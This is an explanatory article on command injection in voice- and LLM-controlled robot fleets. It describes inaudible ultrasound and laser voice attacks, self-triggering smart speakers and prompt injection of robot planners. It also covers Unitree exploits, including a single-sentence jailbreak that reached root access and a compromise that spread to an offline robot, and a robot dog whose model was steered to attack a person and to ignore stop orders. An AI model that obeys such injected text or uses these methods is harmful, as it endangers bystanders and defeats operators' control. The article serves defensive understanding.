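# Machine-to-machine command injection in fleets of voice- and language-controlled robots

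## How robots receive commands and how a command can be false

Machine-to-machine command injection happens when one machine causes another to carry out a command that no authorised person or system gave. The subject has grown as the way people direct robots has changed. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), explains that conventional robots mostly take structured goals through fixed interfaces, while robots built on large AI models may also take in free-form speech, typed instructions, signs in the scene, stored documents and messages from other machines. Any of these inputs can lead to physical movement, so an attacker may not need access to the motor controller.

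Robots that work under shared coordination form a fleet, or a mixed fleet if their makers or types differ. *PIP-LLM* (2025), for example, describes a research system that takes a written instruction about which products belong on which shelves and directs 12 simulated warehouse robots to move them. One instruction from a person becomes many commands, and software issues nearly all of them. Most of the legitimate commands that a robot in a fleet receives therefore come from other machines, which makes an illegitimate one harder to identify.

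### The path of one order

Suppose a warehouse supervisor tells a robot, "Take the pallet to bay 4." Papers on several research systems together describe the stages between the spoken command and the movement of the robot's wheels.

A microphone picks up the spoken command, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. The fetching robot in *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (2026) uses a recognition model called Whisper for this. Unless the designers add a separate check on the speaker, the system records only the words, not who spoke them. This is the first point where another machine could supply the command, because a phone, a television or a second robot within range can play it aloud.

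The text goes next to an LLM planner, a large language model that turns instructions and observations into robot actions. The Hibikino-Musashi system also sends the planner a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings and a list of 12 predefined skills, such as moving and grasping, which the model combines into a plan. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models a design that also includes camera-based scene descriptions, saved notes from earlier tasks and safety policies. Part of this input may come from a wall camera, an online map service or another robot, and each could insert content of its own. If the planner runs in the cloud, the connection is also exposed to attack. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) reports work by Shaikh and colleagues on an interceptor between the robot and the model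 that can change the traffic in either direction. Changing the model's replies bypasses any safety training the model has had, since its original answer may have been sound.

A program must then turn the planner's reply into something executable. In *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025), a script reads the first word of the reply, "move" or "rotate", and issues the matching movement command. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. In this closest published match to the pallet order, an operator types "Move cargo from Security to Admin" into a chat window for a fleet of twenty simulated robots. The model writes a typed plan, a tree of actions limited to four kinds of step: move robots to goals, assemble a formation, disband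 it, or stay idle. A validator checks that every step has the right fields, but not that the plan matches what the operator asked for. In one session the operator asked for a column, and the validator accepted a plan that put the robots side by side.

The plan then goes to the fleet manager, the software that coordinates the robots and plans routes that avoid collisions. In a mixed fleet, another layer translates commands for each model of robot. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a separate driver for each platform, so that one command interface can serve both flying and walking robots. The fleet manager also relies on the robots to report where they are, whether they have arrived, and whether bay 4 is clear, so a false report from one robot can redirect another even if no one has forged a command.

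The chosen robot receives its waypoints through ROS 2, an open-source framework that many robots' programs use to exchange messages. One program publishes a message on a named channel, called a topic, and the programs subscribed to that topic receive it. On an unprotected network, any machine that can publish on the right topic can supply a movement command. ROS 2 has security features against this, which a later section covers. Navigation software on the robot then follows the waypoints and drives the motors. By this stage "bay 4" is a set of coordinates, with no record of the supervisor's spoken command.

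In Nagaraja and colleagues' model, no component along this route independently checked whether a plan was safe. The user interface checked syntax, the middle components passed along what they received, and the dispatcher sent out anything in the right form. No component kept a tamper-evident log, so nobody could trace a movement to a particular instruction after an accident. The researchers analyzed one design for one robot on paper, without testing anything on a machine, and a given warehouse may well have checks that their model lacks.

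### Sound, messages and text

A machine that supplies false content has three ways to carry it, and they call for different defences.

Sound is the most open channel because it needs no password or network connection and carries no sender's address. Huang and colleagues credit Cao and colleagues with demonstrating that attackers can compromise microphone input as well as camera and laser-scanner data. The survey gives a hypothetical example of the consequences, in which a spoken direction sends a robot down a staircase.

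Network and radio messages travel over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, the internet or a fleet's internal channels. They have a defined format, so designers can add a signature and timestamp to each message and program the receiver to reject any that fail the check. Without these checks, the receiving program cannot distinguish a forged message from a genuine one.

Text that another robot's language model reads usually travels inside a network message, but message security does not control how the model interprets the text. For example, an inspection robot could send a correctly signed report that arrives intact but contains a sentence the receiving planner treats as an order.

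One attack can use more than one carrier. For example, a camera may capture a sign, a model may turn the words into a plan, and a network message may deliver the resulting command. Liu and colleagues sort such cases by the first boundary the attacker crosses, which is useful because the last step is often an ordinary, valid message. By their count, there is little research on the parts most relevant to fleets. Of 58 attack records up to August 2026, six concern middleware, networks and outside services and four concern communication between robots, compared with 29 for cameras and other sensors. They warn that these figures measure research attention and are weak evidence of how often attacks occur.

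### Command injection, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Security specialists use "command injection" in two senses. In the older, narrower sense, shell command injection, a program takes input meant as data and the operating system runs it as a command. For example, a robot might accept a file name for a new map and execute part of the name. MITRE's *CWE-77*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the general fault as building a command from outside input without neutralising special characters that could change the command. It also notes that some people use the phrase for any attack that lets an outsider execute commands of their choosing. Machine-to-machine command injection belongs to this broader sense. If a cleaning robot drives off because an unknown device sent it a well-formed "go" message, the fault is that the robot accepted a command from that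 device. MITRE suggests treating such cases as authorisation problems, and filtering special characters would not prevent them because the message is already well formed.

In a prompt injection, a language model treats text as an instruction when it should have treated it as data. The injection is direct if the attacker places the text in the task itself, as when a visitor types a delivery request whose wording leads the planner to disregard its no-go zones. It is indirect if the text arrives through sensors, documents or messages, as when a delivery robot's camera captures the words on a poster and the planner adopts them as a new destination. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes the two by who carries out the attack. The primary user carries out a direct injection and a third party an indirect one, often with the primary user as the victim. In a fleet, the same attack can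 be both. An outsider may inject text directly into one robot's task, and when that robot passes the text along, the next robot receives it as an indirect injection.

Programmers fixed SQL injection by keeping instructions and data strictly apart, so that a database never executes what a user types into a form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two faults is misleading because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training and labelling can make an injection less likely to work, but the article concludes that they may never rule it out and that designers should limit what the model can do if it goes wrong.

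David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a trusted component that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The original example, from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), is a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into its home directory, and it also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing records. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler had no way to separate its own authority from the user's. Hardy's remedy was to make a request carry its own permission, so that whoever names the file must also supply the right to write to it.

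*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy using *R*, the set of permitted pairs of actor and resource. A confused deputy arises when (user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*, and the agent gives the user access anyway. For example, a visitor is not permitted to send vehicles into the cold store, but the fleet manager (the agent) is, and it dispatches a truck there because the visitor asked. Other papers, including *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), apply the term more broadly to any agent that misuses its legitimate authority because of injected content.

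### Five questions to ask of a command

Liu and colleagues argue that a planner should receive information together with its source, authority, integrity and freshness, and that a claim from another robot also needs independent evidence. These requirements lead to five questions about the pallet order.

1. Who sent it? Answering this is authentication, which the glossary of NIST describes as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. A robot that acts on any voice in range does not ask.

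2. May they send it? Authorisation is the check that this sender may give this command to this robot. NIST defines it generally as a right or permission to access a system resource. The supervisor's badge may prove who she is and still not entitle her to send trucks into another company's half of the building.

3. Is it unaltered? Somebody between sender and receiver may have changed bay 4 to bay 14. In a fleet this question is less simple than it sounds, because legitimate components rewrite commands all the time. The software of Tuzov and colleagues removed surplus robots from plans and moved destinations slightly when two carriers would otherwise have met at one point. A signature on the operator's sentence cannot vouch for the coordinates that come out at the far end.

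4. Is it fresh? Replay means sending a genuine old command again so that the robot obeys it a second time. Yesterday's order to drive into bay 4 has a valid sender and intact contents, and today somebody may be standing there.

5. Is what it says true? "Bay 4 is clear" is a claim, and a robot in good standing can send it in error or under an attacker's influence. Liu and colleagues separate false facts from false instructions for this reason: a planner can stay faithful to the supervisor's order and still drive into an obstacle if the map is wrong. No attacker is necessary. In one of Tuzov's runs the software reported that all robots had arrived while one of those in the original request was still at its starting position, because a revised plan had dropped it from the arrival check.

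Provenance, the record of where a command or claim came from and what evidence supports it, matters most for the first and last of these questions. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a document of the web standards body W3C, defines it more generally as information about the people, activities and things that produced a piece of data, which others can use to judge its reliability. The record gives the receiver something to check, such as which sensor detected an empty bay and when, but it does not make the claim true.

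Every case in the following sections fails at least one of the five questions. The fifth has to be answered separately, even when the answers to the first four are good.

### When a machine passes the attack on

A person who tricks one robot into leaving its route has to start again with the next, unless the first robot passes the false command or claim along. The first robot is then an entry robot, meaning one that an outsider can reach and through which false content enters the fleet. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) assumes an attacker who can talk to a single robot and has no other access to the system. A reception robot that chats with visitors might be the entry robot for forklifts that no visitor can approach.

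The second robot also receives the command under better credentials than the outsider had. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes this weakness in software agents. One agent may accept another's instructions without verifying its authority, so a forged message from an agent with few permissions can trigger an action by an agent with many. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an office example of such a chain, in which text in an email leads to a payment. The last service in the chain receives a valid credential from a known caller and has no way to detect that a stranger's text prompted the request. The structure would be the same if the chain ended with a pallet truck moving instead of a payment, though the paper concerns office software and does not test robots.

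Machines can also keep passing on a false command without further effort from the attacker. Security specialists call a flaw wormable if it lets one compromised machine compromise the next without human help. NIST's example for language models is a malicious email that instructs an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. There is some experimental evidence of spread between robots, though not of full worms. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) found that injected text could pass from one robot agent to others through shared prompts, with effects that depended on how the system composed the prompts and which agent the attack targeted.

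The response depends on whether an attacker controls the machine in the middle. If an attacker has taken over its software, operators can disconnect and repair it. If it is working as designed and merely repeats what it received, there is nothing to repair, and the fix has to be made in the robots that accept its messages. *Delegation Without Trust* would require cryptographic proof that the authority behind every step traces back to a grant from a human being. This would expose an order to the pallet truck that no supervisor authorized, but it would not show whether bay 4 is clear.

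## Voice assistants and robots that obey speech from other machines

The order to the pallet truck starts as sound, which doesn't prove who or what made it. The microphones in phones and smart speakers contain a thin membrane beside a fixed plate. Air pressure bends the membrane, which changes the electrical capacitance between the two parts, and a circuit turns that change into a voltage. A supervisor's voice and a recording of it played through a loudspeaker bend the membrane in nearly the same way, so they produce nearly the same voltage. There are small differences, such as some low-frequency sound that loudspeakers give off and human voices lack. But speech-recognition software can recognize the words without them, so a device only uses these differences if its designers add a detector.

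Most of the measurements come from voice assistants, which were sold in large numbers before talking robots were. In 2017 an attacker needed special equipment close to the target, but by 2023 an ordinary computer playing sound from a web page was enough. Some of these experiments unlocked a door, but none used a robot.

### Commands that people cannot hear

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent voice assistants commands in ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. Microphones are supposed to ignore it. An ideal microphone's output is simply proportional to the incoming sound *s*, but real hardware adds a small squared term:

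output = *A·s* + *B·s*²

Here *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the device. Squaring a mixture of high frequencies creates new frequencies, including the differences between the original ones, which can fall in the range of human speech. A suitably prepared ultrasonic signal, inaudible to people in the room, therefore turns back into an intelligible command inside the microphone circuit. The filter meant to remove ultrasound doesn't block the command because it comes after the point where this happens.

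The team tried this on seven speech-recognition systems and 16 types of device, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and the navigation system of an Audi, and it worked on nearly all of them. The range was 2 to 175 centimetres, depending on the device. An Apple Watch carried out a command to switch on airplane mode every time in simulated office noise, but only 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. Those results came from laboratory equipment. A portable version built around a phone reached only 27 centimetres, so an attacker would have had to walk past the target or leave a speaker beside it. Zhang and colleagues also suggested in 2017 that an online video could carry the commands, so that one person's device would trigger others nearby, but they did not demonstrate this.

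*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) overcame the distance limit of sound-based attacks by using light. The devices' microphones respond to a beam of varying brightness as if it were sound, so a laser aimed at the microphone opening can deliver a spoken command from far away, even through a closed window. The researchers tested 17 devices and counted a success only when a device recognised all four test commands three times in a row. Two smart speakers, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus, passed at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones and tablets passed at between 5 and 20 metres. The attack needs a clear line of sight, and its success rate can drop sharply over a few metres. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

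Before publishing their findings in November 2019, the team reported them to Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Ford, Tesla, the lock maker August and the microphone supplier Analog Devices. The laser hit only one of each device's several microphones, yet the devices acted on the command. Comparing the signals from the microphones would be an obvious precaution, but the products lacked this check. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a related method for detecting ultrasound attacks, called EarArray, which relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. Both checks detect an unusual means of delivery, so a loudspeaker playing audible words at normal volume would pass them.

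### Checking whose voice it is

Speaker verification compares a voice with samples the owner recorded in advance. Both research teams tested it, and it did not work well in either test. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on an iPhone 4s to recognise one synthetic voice, then played the wake phrase, "Hey Siri", in 89 other synthetic voices. Siri accepted 35 (39%). They also made two versions of the phrase by splicing together syllables from unrelated recordings, and both worked.

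Sugawara and colleagues trained three phones and an iPad on a woman's voice, then searched a public text-to-speech service for a match. For each device, one of the service's 18 English voices was close enough.

Neither team had to clone anyone's voice. Zhang and colleagues thought in 2017 that imitating a particular owner would be extremely hard, but software that copies a voice from a short sample has since become common. Verification has improved too, so the old percentages are a poor guide to current products. The more lasting problem is that Google's and Apple's phones verified only the wake phrase. Once a matching voice had spoken it, anyone could give the command, so a phone trained on a woman's voice would carry out a command in a man's voice.

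Smart speakers checked even less, because their voice recognition was off by default. When an owner turned it on, they treated unfamiliar voices as guests. Sugawara and colleagues found that Google Home and Alexa speakers then refused to let a stranger buy anything but would still unlock a door. The researchers presumed that the devices blocked purchases because they could not tell which account to bill. In the previous section's terms, the products had some authentication but no authorisation check on unlocking the door. A robot maker could easily repeat this mistake by adding voice recognition to personalise a robot's replies and then assuming that it also stops strangers from making the robot move.

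### A speaker that commands itself

In *DolphinAttack* and *Light Commands*, the attacker supplied the transmitter, but *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) used the target's own loudspeaker. When an Amazon Echo played a recorded command, its microphone picked up the sound and the device carried out the command. To play the recording, the attacker had to either pair a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth during a brief visit or persuade the owner to open a malicious radio-station app. The experiments used the Bluetooth method on a third-generation Echo Dot.

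A second flaw helped the researchers by keeping the Echo from lowering its volume when it detected the wake word. They switched lights off in 14 of 15 attempts, placed phone calls in 11 of 15, and changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9. They also bought something in all 5 attempts, although once it was the wrong product. The success rate depended on where the Echo stood. It reached 99% when nearby objects reflected the sound back, and averaged just over half elsewhere. Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity.

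The attack's main weakness is that people can hear the commands. In three volunteer households, everyone in the same room heard them, but nobody in a non-adjacent room did. An attacker can also wait until night, and a robot in an empty warehouse would have no one nearby to hear the commands.

Some actions required confirmation, which Esposito and colleagues bypassed by having the recording say "yes" a few seconds later. The confirmation used the same channel that the attacker already controlled, so it added almost no protection. A spoken PIN is somewhat better, but Sugawara and colleagues found products that let an attacker keep guessing. Owners can also be tricked into revealing the PIN. Esposito's team built an app that impersonated Alexa and could ask for the PIN, and in household tests it captured all 41 requests that participants made. Participants noticed that the replies were slow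 but attributed this to a bug, and only one switched the device off.

The Echo stopped responding to certain recordings after hearing them many times in a short period, which the researchers took to be a defence against replay. Changing the recording slightly or waiting a few minutes was enough to get past it.

Esposito and colleagues proposed several other countermeasures without testing them. The simplest is for a device to ignore any wake word in the audio it is playing, which is practical because the device has an exact copy of that audio. Another is loudspeaker detection, often called liveness detection, which checks for low frequencies typical of a loudspeaker or for the puff of air that accompanies human speech. The airflow method needs a sensor that the Echo Dot did not have.

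### One device's speaker commands another

A device that ignores its own output can still obey commands played by a nearby computer. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) demonstrated this attack, which Zhang's team had only suggested. The signal is near the highest frequencies ordinary loudspeakers can produce, where people hear very little, so the attacker needs no special hardware and does not have to be in the building. In one experiment, a desktop computer opened a web page containing an apparently silent audio track, and a nearby Android phone picked up the hidden command and opened a smart lock.

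This is machine-to-machine command injection in the full sense. The owner had given no order, and the attacker had not taken over the computer, which was only playing a web page as browsers normally do. The computer had the same role as the entry robot in a fleet.

Sixteen of the 17 devices tested accepted commands from another device's speaker. Xia and colleagues then measured how well the attack tolerated noise, using an iPhone as the speaker and an Android phone 25 centimetres away as the target.

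| Simulated setting | Wake phrase accepted | Command accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 100% | 100% |
| Office | 100% | 90% |
| Café | 80% | 40% |

The speaker's power limits the range. For small mobile devices, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time only within about 10 centimetres, while laptops, televisions and car radios could reach further. The longest distance the researchers report is 4.6 metres. The attack would therefore be much harder in a loud warehouse than in a quiet hospital corridor at night.

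The only device that resisted was an iPhone 6 Plus, which had also largely withstood the ultrasonic attack in 2017. Xia and colleagues traced this to its low-gain amplifier. At ordinary volumes, the amplifier's output stays nearly proportional to its input, so the squared term that recreates the hidden speech remains very small. The low gain also meant that a soft-spoken user could not wake the phone from 2 metres away, while later iPhones responded from more than 5 metres. The researchers suspect that this is why Apple moved to higher-gain amplifiers. If so, the change that made later iPhones more sensitive to quiet speech also made them vulnerable to these attacks.

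Software can instead try to detect the hidden signal. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate ultrasonic commands from ordinary recordings, and it sorted all 14 test samples correctly. But only seven of those were attacks, and a detector that missed 35% of attacks would still catch all seven about one time in twenty. Xia and colleagues argue that a specially made signal can evade this type of detector. Their alternative detects the near-ultrasound itself and made no errors of either kind in simulation. They could not test it on commercial assistants because they had no way to install it.

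### The robot that led others out of a showroom

In November 2024, a video that appeared to show one robot talking others into leaving their workplace spread widely in China. Feng, in *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears*, identifies the leader as Erbai, a small robot made by the start-up Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology, and reports that the footage dates from a night in August. In the video, Erbai rolls up to a group of larger robots in a dark exhibition hall and asks one whether it is working overtime. The robot replies that it never gets off work and has no home. Erbai invites it to come along, and about a dozen robots follow Erbai out.

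Much of this had been arranged in advance. According to the technology site Kocpc, the video's creator said she had ordered Erbai to do it and had set up the experiment with the Shanghai company whose robots were in the hall. Erbai was allowed to obtain those robots' internal operating protocols and the permissions to use them. *Go home*, an article on the German gaming site Mein-MMO, reports that Erbai's developers asked the other company for permission and gave Erbai a few simple commands, along with the task of persuading the other robots.

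The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald quotes Erbai's manufacturer as saying that the whole scene was a staged test, which fits the creator's account. The same article reports that the Shanghai company confirmed its robots had been "kidnapped" and said that Erbai had gained access to their protocol and permissions, which, taken alone, could describe a break-in.

If both companies agreed to the test, Erbai's commands were authorised and the event was not an injection. It is also weak evidence that robots can persuade each other through speech. Erbai had access to the protocol that controls the larger robots, so they may have moved in response to ordinary control messages while the conversation was playing. The companies' statements, as these outlets report them, do not make clear whether the robots were responding to speech or to control messages. An authorised handover, a network intrusion and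 a robot obeying any voice in range would all have looked the same on a security camera.

### A robot dog that treated speech as context

The four studies of voice assistants relied on a wake word followed by a command the assistant already knew. Robots controlled by large AI models can be influenced by input in a less strict format, as a group called BT6 showed at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026. BT6 used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. The group used only the robot's own camera and microphone as inputs, without breaking into the controller, stealing a password or altering the firmware.

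Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (roughly, "A hack? No, they just talked, and the Unitree robot dog attacked a person"), covered the demonstration for the Russian site SecurityLab. The article supports a narrower claim than its headline. In the audio experiment, phrases spoken near the robot entered the model's context, and the model could then select more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the speech. The instruction to run at a person and jump on them came from a QR code, so that part of the demonstration was visual injection. Antipov gives no success rates and mentions no machine as the speaker. A loudspeaker could presumably have delivered the same phrases, but BT6 is not reported to have shown this.

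Even on this narrower reading, the audio result matters for fleets because speech did not have to be a command to change what the robot did next. It could be a remark that a person would ignore, or one that another robot made to someone else. Checking for a wake word would not help because the robot needed none. BT6 sorted the failures into three groups: an outside instruction may make the robot move against its task or its safety rules; context from an attacker may displace the operator as the source of commands; and the robot may ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders because of what it took in earlier. In the third case a spoken order to stop may fail, which is a good reason to keep a physical stop button that does not depend on the model.

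BT6 also examined the firmware and found a built-in skill whose name refers to attacking people, as well as a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A misled model can do more damage when it can call functions like these. Speech can also give attackers access to the software. A talk published by the German hackers' association CCC describes a takeover of Unitree humanoids that starts with one spoken sentence. The next section covers this attack.

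### Defences when robots are supposed to speak to one another

Most of the defences above are designed for systems in which legitimate orders come from people. If a cleaning robot is meant to tell a pallet truck aloud that it needs the aisle, some of these defences stop working and others reject genuine messages.

A perfect loudspeaker detector would block spoken commands from every robot in the fleet, because all of them speak through loudspeakers. It is useful only if the operator decides that machines may never give orders by voice. The pallet truck could then accept spoken commands from people and take all other commands over the network. This is probably the most sensible arrangement for a warehouse, where robots have little need to talk to each other in English.

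Speaker verification can struggle to tell robots apart because a robot's voice comes from a speech engine, which may be the same in every unit of that model and which an outsider may be able to buy. In the 2017 Siri test, the enrolled voice was itself synthetic, and the phone accepted more than a third of the other synthetic voices, even though none had been tailored to match it. A newer system might do much better at distinguishing speech engines, but it would still struggle with two robots that use the same one.

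Recognising known recordings could even backfire between robots. An exact repeat of human speech is suspicious because people never say a sentence exactly the same way twice. But a robot may say "bay 4 is clear" identically fifty times a day, so a filter that rejected repeats would throw out genuine reports while letting through a slightly altered fake.

Checks for ultrasound and for disagreement between microphones are still useful, since a robot has no legitimate reason to speak inaudibly or by laser. Suppressing a robot's own output also still works, but only against commands it plays to itself. None of these defenses stops an audible command from another machine.

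That leaves confirmation through a second channel, which the Echo experiments show must actually be separate from the first. Before moving, the pallet truck could require a button press from the supervisor or a signed network message from the robot that appeared to speak. An attacker who can only make sounds could provide neither. With signed messages, however, the truck would have to wait whenever the network is down, and the spoken order would add little beyond letting people nearby know what is about to happen.

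Even this would not catch a mistaken report from a legitimate robot. If a loudspeaker had misled a cleaning robot about bay 4, the robot would still sign its report when the truck requested confirmation.

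## Unitree humanoids: takeover by voice and Bluetooth, and spread between robots

Commands played through a loudspeaker can trigger only the actions that a robot's voice interface offers. An attacker with root access (full control of the operating system) can send the motors any command, switch off safety checks and use the robot's radios to reach other machines. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers disclosed several sets of flaws that gave outsiders root access to robots from Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes robot dogs such as the Go2 and humanoids such as the G1. In three of these cases, the researchers reported or showed that one compromised robot could compromise another.

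Researchers pick Unitree partly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy, according to Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Other makers' robots may be no more secure. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that a team from DARKNAVY, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, took control of a robot dog made by Unitree's rival Deep Robotics in an hour.

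### UniPwn and the shared key

A new robot is not yet on its owner's Wi-Fi, so the owner's phone has to send it the network name and password another way. Unitree's robots, like many others, use Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range, low-power radio. Authenticating the sender during set-up is difficult because the robot has to accept a message from a phone it has never connected to before.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who named their findings UniPwn, found that Unitree's robots expected encrypted messages but had the keys built into their firmware. Makris had published the keys on X in July 2025. Anyone with them could encrypt messages the robots would accept and pass the test for a logged-in user. The robot then sent the Wi-Fi details to its operating system without checking them, so a command hidden in those details ran with root access.

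That last fault is shell command injection, listed in the US government's vulnerability database as CVE-2025-35027 (NVD, 2025). It also allows machine-to-machine command injection when the sender is another robot. Either giving each robot its own secret or properly checking the Wi-Fi details would have stopped this attack.

The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. They share firmware, according to NVD, and the software in all Unitree models descends from a single codebase called MIT Cheetah. A mixed fleet of Unitree dogs and humanoids can therefore have the same flaw in every robot. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes UniPwn as one of the first public exploits to cover an entire line of robots.

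The attack that Makris and Finisterre published only rebooted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could do much more, such as planting hidden software that copies data and prevents the owner from installing new firmware. Root access makes that plausible.

The two researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and the researchers published the attack on 20 September, while the flaws were still in the firmware and owners had no update to install. The researchers defend this by saying that four months of private contact had achieved little. Makris had also already had a bad experience with Unitree over a backdoor he found in an earlier robot dog, the Go1. He was also worried about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He said they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

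On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off. He added that truly securing one of these robots meant hacking it first, which most owners could not do.

### From one sentence to root access

At GEEKCon, a security competition in Shanghai, Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu of DARKNAVY demonstrated in late 2025 that they could break into Unitree's humanoids through the built-in AI agent. They received a special award for hijacking robots remotely through several previously unknown flaws (GEEKCON, 2025). Their employer, DARKNAVY, started the competition and organises it. The competition's rules forbid contestants to share details with third parties before the manufacturer has fixed the flaws, and early public accounts came mostly from the press.

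That December, Qu and Xu gave a technical talk with their colleague Xuangan Xiao at 39C3, the annual congress of the hackers' association CCC. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, they report that a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to jailbreak the robot's language-model agent, making it ignore its restrictions. They could then run their own code with root access.

In general, an attack like this depends on what the agent can do besides talk. The language model receives the sentence along with a description of its tools, which are programs that do things like make the robot wave or look up a file. The model writes the name of a tool and the input for it, and other software runs the tool. If a tool can start programs and has root access, only the model's response to a sentence prevents a stranger in the room from controlling the operating system. A prompt injection makes the model write a request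 the designers never intended, and the tool carries it out because it came from the agent.

The agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it has authority over the system that the speaker lacks. Better training might make the model harder to jailbreak, but giving the agent less authority is more dependable. If its tools could only start gestures from a fixed list, the same jailbreak would produce an unwanted gesture, such as a wave. The BT6 group's speech experiment on a robot dog influenced which behaviour a model selected, while Qu and colleagues got control of the computer that runs the robot's software.

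Qu and colleagues combined the jailbreak with a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service and report that this gave them complete control of any G1 connected to the internet, including its live camera and speaker, so an attacker did not have to be within earshot. They also altered protected software to unlock movements that Unitree had disabled on a consumer version of the G1. An attacker who takes over a robot may therefore be able to remove limits on motion that exist only in software.

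### The offline robot at GEEKCon

The competition audience also saw the attack spread to a second robot. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), Qu and Xu took over an internet-connected humanoid by voice and then used it to compromise another that had no internet connection. This took less than three minutes. A hacked robot then walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

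Press accounts differ on how the first robot reached the second. Fanatical Futurist names near-field communication (NFC), the technology behind contactless payment cards, which works over a few centimetres. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* refers only to wireless links. In their own summary, Qu and colleagues list Bluetooth, a long-range, low-power radio system called LoRa, and local Wi-Fi as the ways a nearby attacker could hijack a robot. They do not mention NFC or identify the link they used at GEEKCon. They use the phrase "near-field radios" for short-range links in general, which a reporter could easily have taken to mean NFC. The link may have been Bluetooth, which would better suit an attack between robots across a stage, but this is a guess.

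Whichever link it was, the second robot was offline in that it had no internet connection, but its radio still accepted messages. Keeping a warehouse's robots off the internet doesn't isolate them if each one listens for set-up messages over Bluetooth. A connected robot brought into the building could be the entry robot for the rest.

Qu repeated a takeover for a journalist that December. Qiao describes how, after about a minute, the light on a Unitree humanoid's head changed from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. At Qu's command, it then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the attacker first gains remote control, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly.

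### A blocked route and a second way in

While DARKNAVY was working on the humanoids, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, bought a Go2. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two ways they found to gain root access to it and records their dealings with Unitree in unusual detail.

The researchers' first attack, on 26 October 2025, used DDS, the messaging system that usually carries ROS 2 messages. The robot accepted a program over an internal DDS channel without authenticating the sender, and ran it as root. When they reported this, Unitree asked them to try the attack on newer firmware, where it failed because the company had closed off the channel. The vulnerable code was still there, and on the same day they reached it by another route, through data stored in the robot's phone app.

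During the disclosure, somebody passed the confidential technical report outside Unitree, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X, apparently without realising that it was private. The post came down after Laflamme's team contacted him. Even so, Laflamme found the company far more responsive than Makris had. He describes its security staff as overstretched but prompt and respectful, and says the company was trying to rebuild trust after UniPwn. On 19 November 2025 Unitree opened a security response centre where researchers can report flaws.

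In February 2026 Unitree released Go2 firmware 1.1.13, which included patches. Laflamme expected the DDS flaw to remain in the EDU version, the model for education and research, because of those customers' needs.

### UniBLEed and the key to someone else's robot

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 and published his results as *UniBLEed* on 27 August 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two attacks, one over a network and one that starts over Bluetooth. Both give the attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. They affect the G1 EDU with firmware up to 1.5.2. Unitree treats the ordinary G1 as a separate model, and The Hacker News could not confirm whether the flaws affect it or other Unitree robots.

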